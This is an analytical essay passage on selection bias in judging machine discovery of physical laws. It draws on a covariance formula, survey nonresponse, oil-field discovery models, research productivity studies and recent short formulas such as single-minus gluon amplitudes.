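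*Simon on complexity*, a later commentary, objects that the argument predates chaos theory. In a nonlinear system, a small initial difference can grow large, which makes it harder to separate the influence of one subsystem from that of another. This makes prediction difficult, but a chaotic system can still obey a short law. The equations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, fit on a few lines, yet nobody can predict its motion for long. Laws are most likely to remain undiscovered in systems where many variables matter at once, whether or not those systems are chaotic.

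### Choosing what to study

What people discover also depends on where they look and what they count as knowledge. In 1939 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies fish casting a net into the sea. The scientist concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures, which the net cannot catch. The scientist replies that whatever his net cannot catch is outside the scope of his science. *From The Philosophy of Physical Science by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (2013) reproduces the full passage, in which the catch stands for physical knowledge and the net for the senses and intellect people use to acquire it.

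The ichthyologist has a point. In *Scientific Epistemology*, the first chapter of the same book, Eddington argues that every item of physical knowledge must state what some observation has shown or would show. Since a physical law relates measurable quantities, a relation that no observation could ever reveal would not count as an undiscovered law. But people can build better instruments, just as the ichthyologist can use a finer net. He would then have to give up his two-inch rule, though his rule about gills does not depend on the mesh.

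In Eddington's story, a tactful onlooker asks the ichthyologist whether he arrived at his rules by examining his net. The rule that no sea creature is less than two inches long follows from the size of the mesh, without any fishing. Similarly, the brevity of the known laws could come from how people look for laws or from nature itself.

Eddington went much further. According to the philosopher C. D. Broad's *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, he believed that people could deduce all the fundamental laws, and even the pure numbers in them, from how human senses and intellects work. One of these numbers measures the strength of electromagnetism. Eddington's theory made its inverse exactly 137, but measurements now give about 137.036. That failure counts against the idea that our senses and intellects determine everything, but not against the more modest idea that they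 determine some things.

Hamming argues for a version between these two, under the heading "We see what we look for". He notes that about 60% of physical constants begin with 1, 2 or 3, rather than the third expected if all nine digits were equally common, and attributes this mainly to the way people use numbers. He also claims that gravity had to follow an inverse-square law. If an influence spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space without loss, it covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength must fall as 1/r². This reasoning holds for gravity and electricity at ordinary distances, but the force between protons and neutrons falls off much faster. Geometry alone therefore does not determine how a force weakens with distance, and physicists had to measure to find out which forces follow the inverse-square law.

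Hamming also says that science answers comparatively few problems and that almost all human experience lies outside science and mathematics, which makes the successes of science look less impressive. But he concludes that all his explanations together are not enough to account for how well mathematics works.

The physicist Frank Wilczek, in Physics Today (2006), attributes part of this success to physicists choosing topics largely because the mathematics will work, like an archer who draws the bull's-eye around the place where the arrow lands. His example is the quantum Hall effect, which appears in extremely pure semiconductors at very low temperatures in very strong magnetic fields. Physicists have studied it far more than its importance in nature or technology would justify, because it has a rich and beautiful theory. They have had much less success when they chose the phenomenon first.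 Wilczek lists turbulence, friction and protein folding as common and important phenomena that remained "largely mathematical wilderness" despite much effort. Describing the lake, trees, clouds and birds he sees from his porch, he asks which part of the scene anyone could derive from beautiful equations. To see such equations at work, he says, people have to build machines like the Large Hadron Collider and then clean up the data.

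Wilczek's examples need some qualification. Friction has a short textbook law, in which the force is proportional to the load, but the constant of proportionality differs for each pair of surfaces and engineers usually have to measure it. Protein folding is still a wilderness in Wilczek's sense even after AlphaFold 2, which works without a short formula. Wilczek also thinks selection is only part of the explanation, and attributes the rest to the symmetry and locality of nature's laws.

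The choice of which phenomena to study can also keep physicists from finding whole theories. Wigner recalls a student who wondered whether physicists could build a quite different theory that explained just as much if they studied the phenomena they now ignore and ignored some that they now study. Wigner admits there is no definite evidence against this.

### Which limits are human?

A limit that affects every investigator, human or machine, lowers both the discoverability d of a law and the machine success rate s. Such limits support step 3 of the selection argument, that what is hard for people is hard for machines. A limit that affects only people lowers d but may leave s unchanged.

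The growing number of formulas limits computers as well as people. A computer can test far more formulas than a person, but one a million times faster could complete only about three more rows of operations, because each row multiplies the work by nearly a hundred. Jiang and Xue cite a proof that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (2010) proves a related result for equations that describe how a system changes over time. In general, the task is intractable however much data someone has, unless every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

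Both results concern the worst cases. The 2010 paper observes that the systems people encounter are typically much easier, and asks whether some physical principle rules out the hard ones. Simon's remark about systems that escape observation suggests another explanation, that people have mostly noticed and analysed the easy ones.

The number of measurements needed also limits any investigator. When the variables do not separate, a robot laboratory needs the same 10ᵐ readings as a human one, even if it takes them faster. The difficulty of studying systems that cannot be divided into separate parts depends only partly on the investigator. Simon attributes it to the limits of human memory and computation, and machines have more of both, but such systems would also require more data, whoever studied them.

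The choice of quantities and topics depends much more on human traits. Any investigator needs instruments, but the existing ones reflect what people can sense, afford and find interesting. Wigner suggests, with some hesitation, that human intelligence has no special place on an absolute scale, so other intelligences might find theories that people cannot. A machine that chose its own problems and built its own instruments might avoid these limits, but one that receives a table of human measurements would still have them.

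## How far can selection distort a test on known laws?

If a machine's success rate s is related to a law's discoverability d, a test on known laws gives a misleading score, and a short formula gives the size of the error.

### The formula

Suppose someone had a complete list of N laws, with a value of d and s for each. Let D be the average of d, S the average of s, and E[sd] the average of the product s × d. People will have found about N × D of the laws. The machine will recover about N × E[sd] of these, because a law counts here only if people found it (probability d) and the machine recovers it (probability s). The machine's success rate on known laws is therefore:

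E[sd] / D

About N × (1 − D) laws remain undiscovered. The machine would recover N × S laws from the whole list, and N × E[sd] of those are already known, so its success rate on the undiscovered ones is:

(S − E[sd]) / (1 − D)

To subtract the second rate from the first, put both over D(1 − D). The numerator is then E[sd](1 − D) − D(S − E[sd]). The terms containing D × E[sd] cancel and leave E[sd] − S × D, which is the covariance of s and d. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if laws with an above-average d tend to have an above-average s, negative if they tend to have a below-average s, and zero if there is no such tendency. So:

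**success on known laws − success on undiscovered laws = Cov(s, d) / (D(1 − D))**

The denominator is always positive, so the covariance alone decides the direction of the error.

The derivation assumes that s doesn't depend on whether the law is in a textbook. This is reasonable for a program that starts with only a table of numbers. But a language model trained on the textbook may recall the law instead of finding it, which would raise its score on known laws for a reason the formula leaves out.

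Survey statisticians have long used nearly the same formula, because people who answer surveys often differ from people who don't. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), gives each person a probability of responding and an answer, which correspond to d and s. The average answer among respondents differs from the average in the whole population by about Cov/D. Dividing that by 1 − D gives the difference between respondents and everyone else. The bias vanishes if the probability of responding is unrelated to the answer, or if everyone is equally likely to respond, even if very few people do.

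### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose nature has 1,000 laws, of which 100 are simple, 300 medium and 600 hard, and people find them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02, respectively.

| Class | All laws | d | Known | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 240 |
| Hard | 600 | 0.02 | 12 | 588 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.152 on average | 152 | 848 |

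Simple laws make up 10% of all laws, but 53% of the known ones and only 2% of the undiscovered ones. Three machines with different strengths would score as follows.

| Machine | Simple | Medium | Hard | Score on known laws | Score on undiscovered laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same laws easy as people | 95% | 50% | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Finds all laws equally hard | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
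| Finds easy what people find hard | 40% | 50% | 70% | 46% | 64% |

On average, the machine that resembles people recovers 76 simple, 30 medium and 0.6 hard laws from the 152 known ones, a total of 106.6, or 70%. From the 848 undiscovered laws it would recover 19 simple, 120 medium and 29.4 hard ones, a total of 168.4, or 20%. The formula gives the same gap of 50 percentage points. The average of s is 0.275 and the average of s × d is 0.1066, so the covariance is 0.1066 − 0.275 × 0.152 = 0.0648, and dividing by 0.152 × 0.848 gives 0.50.

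A test on known laws would also rank these machines in the wrong order. The machine that resembles people would come first, and the machine for which hard laws are easy would come last, although it would recover three times as many undiscovered laws as the first.

With these values of d, the gap cannot exceed 61 points in either direction. The covariance is largest when a machine recovers every law whose d is above the average of 0.152 and no others, which here means all the simple and medium laws and none of the hard ones. That machine would score 92% on known laws and 31% on undiscovered ones. A machine that recovered only the hard laws would score 8% on known laws and 69% on undiscovered ones. The limit would be higher if d varied more. If people had found every simple and medium law and no hard ones, the first machine would score 100% on known laws and 0% on undiscovered ones.

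The gap between scores on known and undiscovered laws depends more on how unequal the values of d are than on how many laws people have found. If every d in the example were a tenth as large, people would know about 15 laws instead of 152. The machine that resembles people would still score 70% on the known laws, because their mix would be the same, and it would score 27% on the undiscovered ones.

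### Why a bigger test does not help

Testing on more known laws doesn't remove the error, because the additional laws went through the same selection. Election polls are a well-studied example of this problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied a version of the formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 to a survey of 60,000 American adults from the 2024 presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely to be in the sample, and the correlation between responding and voting for Trump was tiny, about −0.0044. But the survey reached only 4,222 people in Texas, where 11.4 million voted. At that sampling fraction, their responses gave about as good an estimate of Trump's share as 19 people picked at random. Part of the correlation came from including people who did not vote, but it was still about −0.0030 after adjusting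 for turnout.

The bias remained even though the pollsters had matched their respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Presumably, people who were alike in these ways still differed in how willing they were to answer. When Chooi applied a correction based on the correlation from the 2016 election, the typical error for Trump's share in a state fell from 13 points to 5. This correction was possible because an election eventually reveals how everyone voted, but there is no such count for undiscovered laws.

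### Reweighting

In the invented example, the machine's score within each class is the same for known and undiscovered laws. Only the mix of classes differs. Someone who knew the mix could therefore correct the score by testing the machine on known laws, computing its success rate in each class, and then averaging the rates with the weights of the undiscovered laws:

(0.95 × 20 + 0.5 × 240 + 0.05 × 588) / 848 = 0.20

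Statisticians call this kind of correction poststratification. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* names it as one of two common ways to compensate for nonresponse. The other is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to respondents who were unlikely to respond. Under the second method, each known law stands for (1 − d)/d undiscovered ones. A known simple law stands for a quarter of an undiscovered law, a medium one for 4 and a hard one for 49, so the 12 known hard laws represent the 588 undiscovered ones.

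The estimate is unreliable because so much weight falls on so few laws. If the machine has a 5% chance of recovering any given hard law, there is a 54% chance that it recovers none of the 12. The corrected score is about 16% if it recovers none, about 22% if it recovers one, and about 28% if it recovers two.

Reweighting also requires the known laws in each class to be typical of the undiscovered laws in that class. Suppose someone sorts laws by expression length alone. Laws of the same length can still differ in whether their variables are accessible. If accessible variables help both people and machines, the known laws of a given length are easier for machines than the undiscovered ones, and reweighting by length leaves part of the gap. Matching on gender and race left the same problem in the poll.

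Reweighting fails when a class has no known members. Suppose the example also included 1,000 laws so hard that people have found none of them. The machine would still score 70% on known laws, and its reweighted score for the original three classes would still be 20%. But there would now be 1,848 undiscovered laws, and its true success rate on them could be anywhere from 9%, if it recovered none of the new laws, to 63%, if it recovered all of them. Reweighting cannot narrow this range, because the machine has no score on the new class to reweight.

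Even when a class has known members, their number doesn't determine how many others there are. In the example, people know 12 hard laws because there are 600 of them and d is 0.02. They would also know 12 if there were 6,000 and d were 0.002, or 60,000 and d were 0.0002, because the count depends only on the product of d and the number of hard laws. With 6,000 hard laws, the machine that resembles people would still score 70% on the known laws, but only 7% on the undiscovered ones. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, describe the corresponding difficulty in surveys. Every expression for the bias requires facts about the whole population, and the covariance is hard to estimate because that takes data from the people who did not respond.

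### Oil fields

Petroleum geologists have a similar problem and have made more progress with it. They want to know how many oil fields remain in a region and how large they are, but they can see only the fields already found. Even a well drilled at random is more likely to hit a given large field than a given small one, because large fields usually cover more ground. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, in which an item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its size.

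Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt (1975) built a model on this idea in *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery*. It describes a play, which is a group of oil pools with similar geology. In the model, the probability that a particular pool is discovered next equals its size divided by the total size of all undiscovered pools in the play. Suppose a play has three pools of 60, 30 and 10 million barrels. Their probabilities of being discovered first are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the expected size of the first discovery is 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 million barrels, although the average pool has only 33 million. If drillers find the largest pool first, the middle one has a 30/40 = 75% chance of being next.

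Real pool sizes are much more uneven than this, with a few huge pools and very many small ones, which makes the bias larger. Kaufman and colleagues simulated plays with lognormal pool sizes, meaning that the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, with an average of 1.8 million barrels and a median of 0.4 million. The first discovery averaged more than 12 times the size of the average pool in plays with 100 pools, and more than 17 times in plays with 1,200. With 100 pools, only the first 20 or so discoveries were larger than average, so someone who took the early discoveries as typical would greatly overestimate the rest.

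The researchers noted that the total number of pools is generally unknown, and said that the model needed more testing before anyone could treat it as valid. Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, tested a related model on the Denver basin, using drilling records from 1949 to 1974. It builds on a model that J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts published in 1958, in which a well's chance of finding a particular field is the field's area divided by the area of the region, multiplied by a constant for how much better than random the drillers are. Drew and colleagues estimated this constant, the discovery efficiency, separately for each size of field, and measured the search by the area that the wells had ruled out. The fraction of fields found is:

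f = 1 − (1 − A/B)ᶜ

Here A is the area ruled out so far, B is the area drillers are willing to drill, and c is the discovery efficiency. If c = 1, the search is random and the fraction of fields found equals the fraction of the area searched. If c = 2.5, searching the first tenth of the area finds 23% of the fields.

By the end of 1957, drillers had found 34 fields of about 2 to 4 million barrels and had ruled out 39% of the area for fields of that size. The efficiency was about 2.6, so the model implies that they had found 72% of such fields. The total was therefore about 34/0.72 = 47, which left 13 to find. The model forecast that drillers would find between 10 and 11 of these by the end of 1969.

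The fraction of fields found plays the same role here as d. The geologists could estimate it because they knew both how many fields had been found and how the rate of discovery had changed during the search. If the 34 fields had been a small part of a huge total, drillers would have kept finding new fields at nearly the same rate per square mile. The rate fell, which meant that the undiscovered fields were running out.

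To check the method, Drew and colleagues used only data from before 1956 to predict what drillers would find from 1956 to 1974. The predictions were close in most size classes. The researchers also found that drillers were two to four times better than random at finding the larger fields, but no better than random at finding the small ones. So the estimated number of small fields remaining depends mainly on the estimate of B, the size of the region being searched.

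Schuenemeyer and Drew (1983), in *A procedure to estimate the parent population*, explain that many small fields also went unreported because they were not worth developing, which led people to underestimate how many remained. When gas prices rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, some of these fields became worth reporting. Attanasi and Drew (1990), in *Economic implications of petroleum field size distributions*, found that in the waters off Texas, the smaller the size, the more gas fields there were. Drew, Attanasi and Schuenemeyer (1988), in *Observed oil and gas field size distributions*, conclude that the sizes of all fields cannot be confidently inferred from the sizes of the discovered ones. The same caution applies to the lognormal curve in Kaufman's model. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, think that discovered fields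 probably follow such a curve because of sampling bias.

Sorrell and Speirs also point out that the rule that large fields come first holds within a play but not between plays. The industry tends to start with the plays that are easiest to explore, and the largest play in the Michigan basin came relatively late. In the Paris basin, data up to 1986 gave an estimate of 15 million tonnes of recoverable oil in total. By 1996, exploration had begun in a second area of sedimentary rock, and the same method gave 46 million tonnes. The earlier estimate was too low because it extrapolated from the first area and missed the second, which was a real example of a class with no known members.

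### Why laws are harder to count

Despite these problems, geologists can estimate how much oil they have not found. The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management does so every five years for the country's outer continental shelf. Its latest estimate is 65.8 billion barrels of recoverable oil, according to JPT's *BOEM Estimates Nearly 66 Billion Barrels of Undiscovered US Offshore Oil* (2026). Nobody can make a comparable estimate for physical laws.

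An oil basin has a limited area, and a map of the wells shows how much of it drillers have searched, but there is no such map for the search for laws. Researchers can count the possible formulas of a given length for a given set of variables and operations, but that count doesn't show how many of the formulas are true, and it leaves out every law whose variables nobody has thought of. So there is no equivalent of B, and without one the number of known laws is consistent with either a small number of undiscovered laws or an enormous one.

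Laws are also harder to separate from one another than oil fields, which are usually distinct. The ideal gas law could count as one law, or as one law plus the laws of Boyle and of Charles and Gay-Lussac that it combines. The choice affects both D and how much the gas law contributes to a machine's score. Laws are harder to size, too. Engineers can estimate an oil field's size in barrels, but laws have no measure of size comparable even to a field's area. Expression length is the obvious candidate, but no one has shown how d varies with it.

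New instruments can open whole areas of physics, much as new technology opens new plays. Before Volta's battery, nobody had found a law of steady electric currents, so an estimate of the number of undiscovered laws made in 1799 by extrapolating from the laws of mechanics would have missed them. Such openings would make the estimate too low, as in the Paris basin, and nobody knows how many are still to come.

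Someone could repeat the Denver test on laws by hiding every law found after 1850, say, and predicting the later ones from the earlier ones. This would check the model only against laws that were eventually found, which have a relatively high d. The Denver test has the same weakness in principle, since it covered only fields found by 1974. But by the end of 1969 the wells had ruled out about two-thirds of the area for fields of 2 to 4 million barrels, and the model implied that only about 5% of those fields were still undiscovered. For laws, we can't tell from the textbooks whether the undiscovered fraction is 5% or 99%.

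## Are the easy laws running out?

The geologists in Denver could tell that oil fields were running out because drillers found fewer per square mile searched. If people find physical laws roughly in order of ease, each new scientific discovery should likewise take more effort than the last. Several researchers have measured this rise in effort, but none counted physical laws.

### Signs of depletion

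The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made an early attempt in a 1978 book. According to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rescher started from the observation that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises by the same amount every year, so Rescher inferred that the number of first-rate discoveries F depends on resources R as:

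F = a log R + b

Each doubling of resources then adds the same number of discoveries. Suppose a field's budget grows by 7% a year, which doubles it every decade, and the field makes ten major discoveries per decade. Each discovery costs twice as much as one did a decade earlier and about a thousand times as much as one did a century earlier.

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, describes science as the exploration of a space whose dimensions are quantities such as temperature, pressure and field strength. People began near the conditions they evolved in, where their senses were enough. Once they have made the major discoveries that one level of technology allows, further ones require more extreme conditions and more expensive equipment. Rescher also thinks that interesting phenomena are not concentrated near human conditions and do not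 become scarcer farther out. On this view, the remaining laws involve less accessible variables than the known ones, but there is no reason to expect them to be longer.

The weak point in Rescher's inference is that someone has to judge which discoveries count as first-rate. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the inference on 19th-century physics and mathematics by counting first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law held except in the early phases of a discipline, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, four times the effort gives twice the result, so returns diminish more slowly while a discipline is young.

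Physics and mathematics showed the same pattern, which weakens Rescher's explanation because mathematicians did not need better equipment. Wagner-Döbler also found that returns in 19th-century mathematics were constant or increasing when measured by new formulas, theorems and axioms. This measure comes closest to counting laws, though it includes many minor results.

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, measured ease more directly, using discoveries that are simple to count. He assumed that large asteroids and large mammals are easier to find than small ones, and that light chemical elements are easier to find than heavy ones, which tend to be rarer and less stable. For each year he averaged the sizes of the asteroids or mammals discovered, or the inverse atomic weights of the elements, and then fitted an exponential curve to the averages.

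| Discoveries | Period | Decline per year | Time for the average to halve | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, by diameter | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammal species, by weight | 1760–2003 | 2.6% | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Elements, by 1/atomic weight | 1669–2006 | 0.75% | 93 years | 0.35 |

R² is the share of the variation in the yearly averages that the curve accounts for. The curve fits the minor planets well and shows their average diameter falling about 170-fold over the period. It fits the mammals and elements poorly, partly because size is an imperfect measure of ease of discovery. Helium, for example, is the second-lightest element, but chemists did not isolate it on Earth until 1895 because it hardly reacts with anything.

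Arbesman models the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease, so growing effort can hide declining ease. Even as new mammal species and minor planets became harder to find, zoologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species per decade, and the number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. A steady flow of new laws would therefore not show that easy ones are still plentiful.

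The decline suggests that zoologists tended to find larger mammals first. Arbesman cautions that it may only reflect what was left to find, since most mammals are small, but random discovery would have kept the average size about the same. The oil-field model has the same size bias, which is just as hard to apply to laws. Arbesman's clearest case of exhaustion is human anatomy, where the last major organ to be discovered was the parathyroid gland, in 1880.

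The best-known figures come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (working paper 2017, published in the American Economic Review in 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divide the growth rate of an economy or technology by the number of researchers working on it. For the United States, they measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s the number of researchers has risen 23-fold and the growth rate has fallen by a little less than half, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

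These results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as an improvement by a fixed percentage, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that people should have expected exponentially growing effort to produce only steady progress. If ten early psychologists made ten discoveries worthy of a textbook page, nobody would expect today's hundred thousand to make a hundred thousand. This is a good reason not to treat falling productivity as a sign that science has decayed, but it isn't evidence against the idea that easy discoveries are running out. One reason the hundred thousand would find far less per person is that the first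 ten had already made the most obvious discoveries.

The science writer John Horgan notes, in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, that the economists are mainly concerned with applied science. A new law may not raise anyone's productivity, and engineers can keep improving crops and chips for decades with laws they already have. The economists' work still bears on whether new fields make up for old ones. Bloom and colleagues consider the possibility that each technology runs out of improvements while new ones, such as electric power and semiconductors, keep replacing it. The economy-wide figure includes growth from new technologies, and it falls too.

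### Other reasons for a slowdown

Researchers could become less productive even if there were as many easy laws left as ever, because a decline in productivity has several possible causes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether productivity is declining, partly because there are at least five ways to measure it and they don't all show the same trend.

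One alternative to depletion is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. Depletion alone gives no obvious reason for people to start later. If learning is the obstacle, someone who already knows everything in a field should make discoveries at the old rate, but if the easy discoveries are gone, that knowledge will help much less. A machine trained on a field's literature comes close to having that knowledge, though it may lack other abilities that discovery needs.

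Another possible cause is the size of research communities. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a model in which researchers either advance knowledge or catch up with what others have done. As the community grows, each member must spend more time catching up, so progress per person falls even if ideas are no harder to find. The paper cites a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found slower progress per person in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields. Comparing equally mature fields helps to separate crowding from depletion, which depends on how much a field has already discovered. A field that shrank would be another test, because progress per person should recover if crowding was the cause, but not if the field had run out of easy discoveries.

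The cause could also be how science is organised. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) lists cautious funding among the usual explanations, but argues that the main problem is that scientists extend existing theories instead of replacing them. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes a 1948 satirical story in which the physicist Leo Szilard presented peer review of grants as a way to slow science down.

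Funding rules differ between countries and change over time. If they were the main cause of the slowdown, countries with different rules should have slowed at different times, and discovery should recover after a reform. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so running out of easy ones should slow every country at about the same time. The comparison would be imperfect, because scientists in different countries read the same journals and follow many of the same fashions.

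These causes could all operate at once, and each could slow discovery without making the remaining laws any longer or more complicated. A general slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the easy laws are running out.

### Short laws found late

Jakob Schwichtenberg argues in *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science* that each discovery opens areas with easy discoveries of their own. For example, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism led to special relativity and quantum field theory. He therefore compares knowledge to a fractal, which shows new detail however closely someone looks, and rejects the comparison to a continent that explorers eventually finish mapping. He thinks newer theories are as simple at heart as classical mechanics, so he sees no reason why discoveries in unexplored areas should be harder.

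He also argues that old discoveries look easier than they were. In a 1983 experiment, Daphna Baratz showed students either a real research finding or its opposite, and most said they would have predicted whichever one they saw. This makes it hard to judge how easy a law was to find, since anyone judging already knows the law.

Another of his arguments is less convincing. Computers and the internet have made it far easier to find information and do calculations, and he reasons that if difficulty had been holding scientists back, discoveries should have surged. But there would also be no surge if few discoveries remained within reach, because better tools would then help little. He also recalls that the physicist Albert Michelson thought most of the grand principles of physics were firmly established, not long before relativity and quantum mechanics. Michelson's mistake shows that such confidence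 can be wrong, but not that it always is.

Dated examples are better evidence than the fractal analogy. The table below gives three, with their lengths counted the same way as those of the textbook formulas compared earlier, which average 11 or 12 symbols.

| Law | Date | Formula | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a black hole | 1973–74 | S = k_B·A·c³/4Għ | 12 |
| Tully–Fisher relation | 1977 | L = a·vᵇ | 5 |
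| Radial acceleration relation | 2016 | g_obs = g/(1 − exp(−√(g/g₀))) | 10 |

Physicists had all four constants in the formula for a black hole's entropy (c, G, ħ and k) by 1900, and general relativity by 1915. They lacked the idea that a black hole has entropy in proportion to the area A of its horizon, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the early 1970s. Because A·c³/Għ is a pure number, the units then fixed everything except the factor of a quarter, which Stephen Hawking obtained in 1974 by calculating the radiation a black hole should give off. Nobody has confirmed the formula by measurement, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero.

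The Tully–Fisher relation connects the luminosity of a spiral galaxy to its rotation speed, using constants fitted to data. To find it, astronomers needed an instrument that could detect the radio waves that hydrogen gas in a galaxy emits at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Rotation spreads this signal over a range of wavelengths, which lets astronomers measure the speed. They first detected the signal in 1951, and Brent Tully and Richard Fisher published the relation 26 years later, once enough galaxies had been measured.

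The radial acceleration relation relates the acceleration that keeps stars and gas in orbit around a galaxy's centre (g_obs) to the acceleration that the gravity of the visible matter would cause (g), using a constant (g₀) of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert established it in 2016 from 153 galaxies. They needed infrared images, which gave more reliable estimates of the mass in stars.

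When g is a hundred times g₀, the formula gives almost exactly the acceleration expected from visible matter. When g is a hundredth of g₀, it gives about ten times the expected acceleration. At such low accelerations the formula reduces to g_obs = √(g·g₀). Substituting g_obs = v²/r and g = GM/r² cancels the distance r and leaves v⁴ = GMg₀. This is a Tully–Fisher relation with mass M in place of luminosity, so the 2016 law contains a version of the 1977 one. The date of 2016 is also debatable, because Mordehai Milgrom had proposed a similar rule in 1983 as a change to the laws of motion.

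These examples show that short laws can be discovered late, including one with fewer than half the symbols of the average textbook formula. They don't show that late laws are usually short, because the examples were chosen for being short. A fairer test would be to date all 852 formulas in the Cambridge handbook and check whether length rises with the year of discovery, both within each branch of physics and overall.

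### A short formula in an old theory

A result from February 2026 shows that a short formula can also go unnoticed in a theory physicists already have. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A scattering amplitude is a number that gives the probability that certain incoming particles will produce certain outgoing ones. Physicists usually calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the process can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the sum is sometimes very short. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its motion. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published a formula for collisions with exactly two minus gluons, and it has a single term for any number of gluons.

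Physicists mostly presumed that the amplitude with only one minus gluon was zero, at least at tree level, which excludes diagrams with closed loops. The standard argument relies on a convenient choice of reference direction. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out that this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. The amplitude can then be nonzero, but its general expression is long, with 32 terms for six gluons.

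In a narrower region, where one gluon decays into all the others, the expressions for three to six gluons shrink to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model made by OpenAI, conjectured a formula for any number n of gluons, and another OpenAI model proved it. The amplitude, apart from standard factors, is a product of n − 2 terms:

½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. A term is zero if its two signs differ, and +1 or −1 if they agree, so the whole amplitude can only be −1, 0 or 1. Guevara and colleagues checked the formula by hand with a recursion equivalent to adding the Feynman diagrams. Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* quotes the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had been curious about the problem for fifteen years, calling the formulas "strikingly simple".

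The formula follows from the established theory of gluons, so it is not a new physical law, and anyone with enough patience could work out any particular case from the diagrams. No experiment can create the situation it describes, because real momenta can line up in this way only in a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. The formula does show that an expression's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. It is short, but deriving it directly requires calculations that grow very quickly, and most physicists had no reason to try because they expected the answer to be zero.

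In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) reported a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity. For five gravitons, the full expression has 44 terms, but in one region it reduces to a product of three short factors. This result also follows from known theory. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derived the general rule that such amplitudes vanish and noted the half-collinear case as an exception.

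### Within fields and between them

The evidence suggests that easier discoveries within a field tend to come first, as long as people keep searching with similar tools. The clearest case is the decline in the size of newly found asteroids, and the diminishing returns of 19th-century physics once it had matured fit the same pattern. Even under these conditions the order is loose, as helium shows.

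There is much less reason to expect such an ordering between fields. Ohm's law has three symbols and Kepler's third law has five, but Ohm's law was discovered two centuries later because its discovery depended on the invention of the battery. Similarly, explorers tend to find large oil fields first within one geological area, but not across areas. The order in which fields of physics open depends on when someone builds an instrument or has an idea, and the short laws of a new field can be discovered soon afterwards.

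Undiscovered laws in well-explored fields are therefore probably harder than the known ones, while those in unexplored fields could be as short as Ohm's law. Evidence about the order in which laws were discovered can't show whether most undiscovered laws are long, because that depends on how many fields remain unexplored.

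## Is nature simple enough for unknown laws to resemble known ones?

If all laws of nature are simple, the known ones would be short and low-dimensional without any selection effect, and undiscovered laws should resemble them. Frank Wilczek, who compared physicists to an archer drawing the target around his arrow, thinks selection cannot be the whole story. He argues in Physics Today that physicists looking for beautiful laws would have failed if there had been none, just as explorers never found El Dorado because it wasn't there. He also finds it easy to imagine worlds without beautiful laws, such as those of Aristotle and the designers of Super Mario Brothers.

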